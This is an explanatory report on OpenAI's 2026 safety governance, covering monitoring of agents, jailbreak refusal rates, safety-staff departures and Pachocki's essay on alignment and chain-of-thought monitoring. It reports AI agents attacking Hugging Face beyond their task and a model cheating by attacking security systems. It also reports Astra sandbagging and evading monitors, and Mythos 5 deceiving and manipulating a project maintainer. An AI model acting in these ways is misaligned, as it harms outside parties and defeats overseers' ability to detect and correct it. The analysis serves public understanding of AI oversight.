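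OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. This pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so the Critical rating was not the only reason for it. Under the new monitoring system, simple detectors check every word or word fragment the model produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run a model.

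OpenAI aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes after the system detected something suspicious. For the most serious alarms, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and they were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. In the worst case, an agent could therefore continue for about an hour. That is a long time for a model that can break into well-protected systems without help, although its isolated environment was supposed to limit what it could reach.

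For release, OpenAI had to deal with two dangers, people who misuse the model and a model that takes harmful actions nobody authorized. On the first, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

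$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%$$

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, and it covers only refusals. OpenAI also had classifiers that look for misuse, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky. Still, the calculation shows why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone.

Staff based a test for unauthorized actions on the Hugging Face incident. They gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection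 when staff instructed it to, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI hasn't reported that Astra hid anything in the cheating test, but Astra's good behavior there would be more reassuring if the company could better tell when the model is hiding something.

Only a small group of testers had access to Astra's full hacking abilities at first. OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyberdefense as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026), so the restriction had a financial cost. It also had a downside for safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

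### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

The answer depends on how strictly one reads "halt". OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls, and some training and testing continued. It could argue that it had specified the safeguards by announcing those controls on 7 August, so work that met them could continue. It could also argue that Astra wasn't officially Critical until 1 September, but this argument is weaker because the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. And OpenAI was deciding what the standard should be while it developed the model that had to meet it, which a framework written in advance is supposed to prevent.

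In 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It doesn't seem to have done so, since the definition of Critical that it applied to Astra is almost word for word the one from April 2025. In its post of 18 August the company said only that it "will evolve" the framework, which Constantin (2026) reported as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In August, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) called the framework a 29-page document, but the April 2025 version has 21 pages. The site may have miscounted, or there may be a later edition with the same cybersecurity threshold.

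On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It did not replace the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach in the announcement. OpenAI also said that the older policy includes practices beyond what the law requires, and these are presumably still voluntary.

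### The rules in late 2026

As far as the public can tell, the April 2025 framework is still OpenAI's basic policy, but much of what the company now does for its most dangerous models comes from later posts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to show that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't yet make them as rigorous for AI, and said it was working on a framework to turn the new practices into rules.

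That is a big change from 2025, when the tests centered on release. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before any customer was involved, so a policy focused on launches would have applied too late.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical for cybersecurity. The same month it described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a closed environment. Before and during use by its own staff, it tests whether the model acts as its developers intend (alignment) and monitors it closely. When customers get access, it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

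The rules for the research stage have become much stricter, judging by 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report from a Japanese news site. Models train without an internet connection, and the system automatically stops the job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output then ends within 35 seconds. This figure isn't directly comparable with the half-hour limits of August, because it leaves out the time needed to notice a problem. The automatic stop is probably the more important improvement, since it doesn't depend on anyone answering an alarm.

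On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Reviewers of the 2023 framework had asked for outside members on the Safety Advisory Group, but the assessors are not members. Under the published framework, the chief executive still decides whether to release a model, and the board can reverse that decision.

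## Was his exit part of a wider loss of safety staff?

OpenAI lost many senior safety people between May 2024 and October 2026, and some of them publicly accused the company of neglecting the dangers of its work. Madry left in the same period, but he didn't join the critics and had been out of the preparedness post for 22 months, so the other departures are poor evidence that he left over safety. Several of the people who left knew OpenAI's safety work well and thought it inadequate, so their departures are better evidence of problems with that work.

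### Who left, and what they said

| When | Who | Post on leaving | Stated reason | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-head of Superalignment | Other interests, which he would reveal later | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-head of Superalignment | "Disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities" | Anthropic |
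| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Limits on publishing: "for me the constraints have become too much" | Independent policy research |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng | Safety executive | None quoted | Thinking Machines Lab, then OpenAI again in July 2026 |
| May 2026 | Aleksander Madry | Researcher | A venture on AI's economic effects, according to AIChief | Reportedly back at OpenAI by November 2026 |
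| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | None quoted | Not reported |
| October 2026 | David Robinson | Safety team member, formerly led its transparency work | OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" | Not reported |
| About 1 October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | Safety and alignment staff | OpenAI dismissed them; the reasons are in dispute | Not reported |

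Of the people here who chose to leave, only Leike and Robinson openly gave OpenAI's approach to safety as their reason. Leike wrote on X that a long disagreement had reached "a breaking point" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*).

Brundage was more guarded. He wrote that people often dismiss warnings about AI from within the industry as hype, and that he would be freer to publish outside it. He accused AI companies of cutting corners on safety without singling out OpenAI, and he had shown Altman a draft. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial.

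OpenAI had given parts of Brundage's job to newer executives over the years, and at about the time he resigned, his economics group was going to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggested that losing the group after the earlier changes might have been another reason he left. Madry had lost responsibilities too, but he stayed for almost two years afterward.

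Sutskever's exit shows why a polite farewell is weak evidence of someone's reasons for leaving. He had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, then changed his mind, and he never returned to the office, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. When he resigned six months later, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and he endorsed its leaders. Fortune (2024) took this to mean that he wasn't leaving over safety, but he went on to found a company called Safe Superintelligence.

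The Next Web covered Heidecke's exit and looked back at Weng's time at OpenAI, but quoted neither of them on why they left. Heidecke's departure became public a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The two events may be connected, but the timing alone doesn't show that they are.

### The teams that closed

OpenAI closed Superalignment within days of its leaders' resignations and moved its work into other research groups. It had created the team only in 2023, to work out within four years how to make superintelligent AI safe. Leike complained that the team had been "struggling for compute", and Fortune later reported that it never got the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised. Fortune's report is stronger evidence of neglect than a farewell post because it concerns a specific promise.

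An article in Lawfare concluded that the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, cited the Preparedness Framework as a way of making safety work more systematic in their reply to Leike, which a forum user reposted as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They also acknowledged that future systems would need "an enormous amount of foundational work". Lawfare's conclusion went too far, because Madry's team was still testing for catastrophic risks at the time. But the framework was mainly for measuring dangers and deciding on safeguards, and could not replace research into how to control an AI smarter than its makers.

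Two months after that reply, OpenAI moved Madry out of preparedness. Obsolete included the move in its account of OpenAI's decline and wrote that his safety responsibilities had gone to a different team and been "effectively deprioritized". The article offered no evidence that they had been deprioritized. OpenAI had given them to two senior people, Candela and Weng, which doesn't look like neglect, although neither kept them for long.

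The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when Brundage resigned. It had advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for very powerful AI. Brundage told staff that its members would move to other teams and that some projects would go to Mission Alignment, a new group under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI closed that group too in February 2026, after 16 months, and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Some of this work may have continued elsewhere, but the people doing it had twice lost a team and a leader devoted to it, which would make any long research project harder.

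### What can keep a leaver quiet

In May 2024, the day after Leike left, the public learned that OpenAI had been making departing employees sign lifetime promises not to criticize the company or disclose its information. Anyone who refused could lose the company equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. Obsolete traced the practice back to at least 2019. It came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned after losing confidence in OpenAI, refused to sign and gave the details to a journalist at Vox.

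These terms are a good reason to read little into friendly farewells from before that time. They matter less in Madry's case, because there is no evidence that OpenAI imposed anything similar on him two years later. Robinson's essay also shows that a safety employee could leave in 2026 and immediately criticize the company.

Money may still matter in other ways. OpenAI has bought back shares from its staff, and two former employees told Fortune that many people made around $10 million each. People who have sold their shares can more easily risk offending the company, while those who still hold some as it prepares for a stock market listing have a financial reason to avoid it.

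Departing employees might also keep quiet for the sake of safety. Obsolete suggested that if OpenAI's culture can still change, public criticism could do harm by discouraging careful people from working there. Obsolete was guessing about Brundage, but he did encourage people to work at OpenAI if they took seriously how their words and actions would affect its culture. OpenAI had also offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the offers might compromise his independence or appear to. Other researchers who hope to work with OpenAI after leaving have a similar reason to stay on good terms with it.

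Former staff can also criticize OpenAI some time after leaving. Jeffrey Wu, who worked on AGI safety, left in July 2024. In September, after reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company, he told Vox that "we can say goodbye to the original version of OpenAI".

### Robinson's argument

Robinson gave his reasons for resigning in an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2026. He had previously led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He called his colleagues smart and hardworking and didn't accuse them of bad faith. He thought the problem was that the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

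Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Such a company expects some failures and learns from them, which is reasonable as long as no single failure does too much harm. Robinson argued that the stakes were rising with the models' abilities, and cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to prevent such failures, and he wanted them to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of backup and slow, careful planning are meant to keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

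An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). The spokesperson said OpenAI was also making sure that models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

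Only the last of these statements addresses Robinson's complaint about speed, and it is an assurance rather than evidence. OpenAI gave better evidence that week when it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, which a company that cared only about the next launch wouldn't have done. OpenAI had also just called for developers to adopt the kind of safety case used in the nuclear industry, so it agreed with Robinson that the industry was an example to follow.

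The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because engineers understand fairly well how a reactor can fail and can design each backup for a known fault, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. But some layers of protection, such as OpenAI's newer practice of training models offline, don't require much understanding of the model and would help against many kinds of failure.

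### The three dismissals

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The company said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October, the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI responded the next day. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the Associated Press quoted OpenAI's statement that the firings followed a "breach of trust" and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

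OpenAI didn't disclose what each person had done. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It didn't link the firings to the Hugging Face attack or to METR, the nonprofit it had asked to investigate the attack independently.

The researchers gave more detail:

- **Korbak** was METR's technical contact during the investigation. He said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
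- **Balesni** had also worked on the investigation, and was negotiating with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI by reading its written reasoning. The letter's account is that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.
- **Wang** said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

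All three denied leaking information for an article in The Information on 1 September about the technique behind Astra. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for AI that people can't monitor. They had also heard rumors about a memo to the board, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Korbak and Balesni don't deny dealing closely with outsiders, and Wang doesn't deny opening the email. They say that they had permission, or that what they did was normal at the time. They also wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". They could have broken a rule, as OpenAI says, that nobody had enforced a month earlier. It would help to know whether OpenAI let other employees do similar things, but neither side has published evidence on that.

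Employers often keep the details of dismissals private, so OpenAI's vagueness isn't proof of a pretext. But someone on the safety team who needs to talk to an outside evaluator can't tell from the public statements what would get them fired. The letter warned about this "chilling" effect, which could occur even if each dismissal was justified.

In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported the firings in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, couldn't establish what the two had supposedly leaked.

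Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to restrict what outside auditors could see. OpenAI told NPR that it hadn't abandoned its commitment to safety (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In November, it announced METR as one of its embedded assessors, so it hasn't ended that work, though how much the assessors can see matters as much as their presence.

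### Other departures, and some arrivals

Many people with no connection to safety also left OpenAI in 2026. Brad Lightcap, its former chief operating officer, announced his exit in August. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) lists seven other notable departures that year. Of the seven, only Heidecke and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had jobs close to safety. Bakalar left after less than a year, without a public announcement. The list doesn't include Madry, so it is incomplete.

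The other five were Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles, Srinivas Narayanan, Barret Zoph and Fidji Simo. Some had obvious reasons to go. Peebles ran the video app Sora and left weeks after OpenAI announced plans to discontinue it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). Simo cited a long medical recovery. Lightcap wanted to "start something new" and wrote that he believed in OpenAI "more than ever". Madry's reported plan to start his own venture seems closer to Lightcap's reason for leaving than to Leike's.

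OpenAI was also rehiring people who had left. In January 2026, Simo announced the return of three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, the company Mira Murati started after leaving OpenAI (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). One of them, Zoph, resigned again five months later. When people move between companies this quickly, a single departure is weak evidence of a serious dispute.

Weng's return in July was even quicker. She stepped down from Thinking Machines on a Tuesday, citing stress and illness, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was rejoining. According to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026), her new subject is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. OpenAI's framework treats this as a source of catastrophic risk, but the article describes her job as developing the ability rather than guarding against it, so her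 return doesn't make up for the loss of a safety executive.

OpenAI also recruited people for safety work. Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026 to run preparedness. The three people OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had been valuable recruits too. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of the safety group Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before rejoining OpenAI in 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI started a fellowship for outside safety researchers. Some of the departures were also moves within a small field. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, took their expertise to Anthropic.

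### Was the turnover unusual?

Meyer wrote that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months before August 2024. The figure appears to come from Kokotajlo, whose account Fortune (2024) published that month. Fortune named eight people who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo knew the staff well, but he was a critic who had resigned in protest, and his count depends on whom he considered to be working on AGI safety.

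A normal rate for comparison is hard to find. Obsolete looked up the authors of four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 who were at OpenAI when the papers came out, only five were still there in October 2024. If the average gap was about five years and people left at a steady rate, the share leaving each year was

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{29}\right)^{1/5} \approx 30\%$$

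At that rate, about 16% of a group would leave in six months. Losing half in roughly that time would be three times as fast, which suggests that something unusual happened to the safety staff in 2024. The comparison is rough, partly because Obsolete may have counted some authors twice. Several of the 29 also left to found Anthropic, reportedly after a dispute over safety (Anthropic rejects that account), so the rate already includes an earlier exodus and isn't a normal baseline.

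The figures are even less useful for 2026, because none of these reports gives the number of safety staff at OpenAI that year, how many left, or the turnover in the rest of the company. Total headcount doesn't help much either. It grew from about 770 in November 2023 to 1,700 eleven months later, so the company could have hired more safety staff than it lost and still had far fewer people with long experience.

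Counting departures also misses people who are worried but stay. Korbak and colleagues mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition Pacing the Frontier. But a signature shows what someone was willing to endorse at the time, and they may think differently a year later. More than 700 of the 770 employees signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return, and at least one of them later had second thoughts.

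### Did Madry leave over safety?

The case that he left over safety rests mostly on the departures of other safety leaders. He had led a safety team and lost the post, and others in similar roles left before and after he did, some of them angry. On these facts alone, a safety motive would be a reasonable guess.

His lack of public criticism counts against that guess, but only a little. Suppose the chance of a safety motive looked like 40% beforehand, that half of the people who leave over safety say so, and that nobody else does. The chance after a farewell with no complaint would be

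$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6} = 25\%$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why his silence should lower the estimate without settling the question. If fear or loyalty kept most unhappy people quiet, his silence would be even weaker evidence.

Leike was running a safety team when he resigned, and he blamed decisions that affected its work. When Madry left, he had been in research for 22 months, since July 2024, and had spent part of that time helping to run a business for large customers. He could still have objected to how OpenAI handled safety, but his job no longer involved facing those decisions every day. The attack on Hugging Face and the dismissals happened after he left, so they can't have been his reasons.

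Madry's interest in economics doesn't settle the question. Brundage listed AI's economic impacts among the subjects he meant to study after leaving, alongside the regulation of frontier AI, so a person can care about both. Madry's reported return to work on AI's dangers is harder to reconcile with his having left in protest. Someone who had resigned because OpenAI ignored those dangers would need a good reason to go back within six months, such as having been persuaded by the summer's events that the company was changing.

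## What did he plan to do outside OpenAI, and why did he go back?

Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on AI's economic effects. News of his return came out five months later, and it is unclear how far he had got by then. His new job is to work on the dangers of AI with Jakub Pachocki, who resigned the same night as Madry in November 2023. The headlines and summaries of the reports on his return don't give his reasons for going back. Pachocki's September essay explains what he thinks the dangers are, so it is the best public guide to what Madry may be working on.

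### The economics project

AIChief called the project a "new venture", which could mean a company, an institute or a series of studies. Its one-paragraph summary names no partners or funders, but a text that short would probably leave out any Madry had found. The headlines and summaries about his return don't mention the project, so he may have dropped it or be continuing it on the side. In November Money.pl still described him as a professor at MIT, where he could do such research without OpenAI.

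He was interested in the subject before he joined OpenAI in May 2023. That March, he told a US House subcommittee that the government shouldn't leave the future of AI to big technology companies. He and five colleagues, including Sarah Cen of MIT, then published an essay called *AI Supply Chains (and Why They Matter)*, about what happens when many products depend on a few companies' models.

### How an AI supply chain works

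An AI supply chain is the set of companies whose work goes into an AI product. A few developers train large general models, which takes more money and computing power than most companies have. Other companies rent access to one of these models or adapt it with their own data, then sell the result as a product or as a component of someone else's. Hospitals, banks and individuals use the product, often without knowing which model is inside it.

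A small software company can lose its product if the developer raises its prices or withdraws the model, while the developer would hardly notice losing one small customer. The software company usually can't see the training data, so it may miss a fault that came with the model. If it finds the fault, it can only work around it in its own product. Every other product built on the model stays faulty until the developer fixes the model.

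Suppose 100 companies sell software that summarizes patients' records for doctors. Sixty use model A, 30 use model B and 10 use model C. Each model has a 5% chance per year of developing a serious fault, such as leaving drug allergies out of the summaries, and the fault affects every product built on that model. For comparison, suppose each company had instead trained its own model, with the same independent 5% chance of a fault.

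| | 100 separate models | Three shared models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty products per year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of a year with no faulty product | 0.6% | 86% |
| Chance that 60 or more products are faulty in the same year | Practically zero | 5% |

The average is the same, but with shared models the faults come rarely and all at once. Buying a second product as a check also helps less than a hospital might expect. If it picks two of the 100 at random, the chance that both use the same model is

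$$\frac{60\times 59 + 30\times 29 + 10\times 9}{100\times 99} \approx 45\%$$

Sharing has advantages too. The developer of A can do far more testing than a small company can, and one repair fixes 60 products. If the extra testing cut A's chance of a fault to 1%, the average number of faulty products would fall from 5 a year to 2.6. But all 60 would still fail together in any year when A failed.

Market power is concentrated at the top of the chain, where there are few suppliers and switching is expensive. Suppose one of the companies using A takes in $100 a year per doctor, pays A's developer $20 and spends $50 on everything else, leaving a profit of $30. Model B is just as good and also costs $20, but rebuilding and retesting the product for B would cost $15 per doctor. Over a single year, the company gains nothing by switching until A's price passes $35, so A's developer can take up to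 half of the company's profit. The developer has less power if the company plans several years ahead, because the company pays to switch only once, or if the company can download a comparable model and run it on its own computers. But the developer could also start selling its own record-summarizing product, and would then compete with companies whose costs it controls.

Madry kept working on the subject while he was at OpenAI. He co-wrote *AI Supply Chains: An Emerging Ecosystem of AI Actors, Products, and Services* (2025) with Aspen Hopkins, Cen and colleagues. They represented the chain as a network of suppliers and users, and showed that the design choices of a model's developer affect the products that others make by retraining it. They also found that explanations of a model's output can become misleading as they pass from one company to the next. By then Madry worked near the top of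 such a chain, helping to lead OpenAI's consulting service.

This doesn't show what the 2026 project would have covered. The supply-chain work is mostly about relations between companies, but AI Prompt Packs mentions labor markets, which suggests that he also wanted to study jobs and wages.

### The return

On 23 October 2026, a headline in La Nación linked Madry's return to growing concern about AI's progress. The concern could be his, OpenAI's or the public's, so the headline is weak evidence of why he went back.

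Madry then gave an interview to Biznes Klasa, a series on Money.pl. The headline of 1 November quoted a call for "far-reaching caution", which closely matches a sentence in Pachocki's essay, "This is a time that calls for extreme caution." Madry may have been repeating his colleague's words, or Money.pl may have taken them from the essay for the headline. The next day's Money.pl headline began with "Nobody is prepared", which definitely comes from Pachocki, but it also included a warning from Madry himself, which suggests that he shares the worry. A week later he was a guest on Didaskalia, an interview program on Wirtualna Polska, in an episode titled "The joking is over".

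These headlines and summaries describe what Madry will do, but not why he agreed, what his title is or when he starts. The two Polish interviews are the best place to look for his reasons. It is also unclear how his job relates to the safety organization under Saachi Jain.

### Why Pachocki thinks nobody is prepared

Pachocki set out his fears in *An Alien Mind* (2026) on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Altman shared the essay on X and called it an important post, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polak z OpenAI bije na alarm* (2026). It doesn't mention Madry.

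Pachocki expects, based on OpenAI's internal results, that AI could keep improving at its current pace until it largely drives its own development. He foresees jumps in ability over the next few years at least as big as those since 2023. He doesn't think the people building these systems understand them well enough for progress like that. AI is "grown more than designed", he wrote, because training repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, and researchers have to experiment on the result to find out what they have made. Current methods also tend to improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones.

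Pachocki worries most about alignment, which he divides into two kinds. Goal alignment means that a model tries to do what someone has asked. Value alignment means that it keeps to general principles, such as honesty, even when its instructions conflict or the situation is unlike anything in its training. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. It is also hard to test, because a developer can't try every situation in advance.

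Developers have two main ways to train for it, and he sees a weakness in each. One is to reward good behavior while the model is learning to complete tasks, usually by having another AI grade its actions against written principles. This works well on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents followed a rule against tricking people but did other things clearly outside their task.

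The other way is to shape the text that a model learns from, to give it good tendencies from the start. Pachocki warned that these may not survive later training on very hard tasks, because the model can learn to twist its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thought recent incidents with another company's model, which he didn't name, had probably shown this. Rzeczpospolita described a case that may be one of them. In a test disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute in August, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented false identities and tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It also manipulated the person in charge of the project to get the code accepted.

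### Reading a model's reasoning

Pachocki doubts that anyone will soon have a good theory of how models behave in new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks being able to check a model's alignment is arguably even more important than the methods for aligning it. OpenAI mainly checks this by reading the model's chain of thought.

The method depends on not rewarding or punishing that reasoning during training. If OpenAI rewards only the result, the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look innocent, so bad intentions are more likely to show up there. If trainers punished suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to stop writing it down and still act on it. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from customers when it launched o1-preview in 2024, mainly because showing it would have created pressure to make it look acceptable. Pachocki gave a second,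 less important reason, which was to keep others from training their own models on it.

He reported that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, and gave three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
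- Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

Rzeczpospolita wrote that the method was becoming useless, which goes further than the essay. Pachocki still called the method critical and thought the problems might be solvable, for instance by also training monitors that directly examine the network's internal activity. But he expected doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress in general.

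Madry's background in reasoning research would suit him well to this problem. It is only a guess that this is his assignment, because the descriptions of his job are much more general.

The job may also be broader than his old one, which was mainly about people misusing AI. Pachocki expects it to become harder to distinguish misuse from AI acting on its own. He thinks a very capable agent trained to do harm is likely to go beyond what its trainer intended. He also predicts that some agents will pursue their own aims and use bargaining, deception or blackmail to get people to help them.

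### Slowing down while staying in front

Pachocki considers defense the best argument for quickly training much smarter models. He wrote that there is only "a narrow window" in which to use the best available models to secure critical systems. Later models could help invent new kinds of protection and stop rogue agents as they act. But he warned against using defense as an excuse for recklessness, and called it absurd to race ahead regardless of the consequences.

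His position is still awkward. OpenAI focuses its research on AI that can improve itself because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Yet he wrote that he wasn't endorsing a great acceleration of such research as the right choice for researchers collectively. The usual defense is that a company that stops competing loses its influence over how the others develop AI. That is a fair point, but every leading developer can make it, and if they all do, none will slow down unless a rule binds them all.

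Pachocki proposed turning voluntary policies like the Preparedness Framework, whose first version came from Madry's team, into safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing development. Outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce them. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

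Warsaw Business Journal's *Polish scientist at OpenAI proposes limit to development of AI* (2026) reported on 23 November that Pachocki had proposed voluntary industry limits on advanced AI until safety and monitoring methods are stronger. He wrote something similar in September, so the proposal may not be new. Madry was reportedly back at OpenAI by then, but it is unclear whether he had any part in the proposal.

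Pachocki wrote little about the economy in his essay. He set aside the second of OpenAI's three main aims, which includes economic growth, because he considers safety far more urgent. But he warned of an extreme concentration of power once a few people with a large computer can do work that used to take thousands of experts. This resembles the concern about a few companies at the top of the supply chain. Madry might be able to pursue some of his economic questions in the new job, although OpenAI is one of the companies he would have to study.
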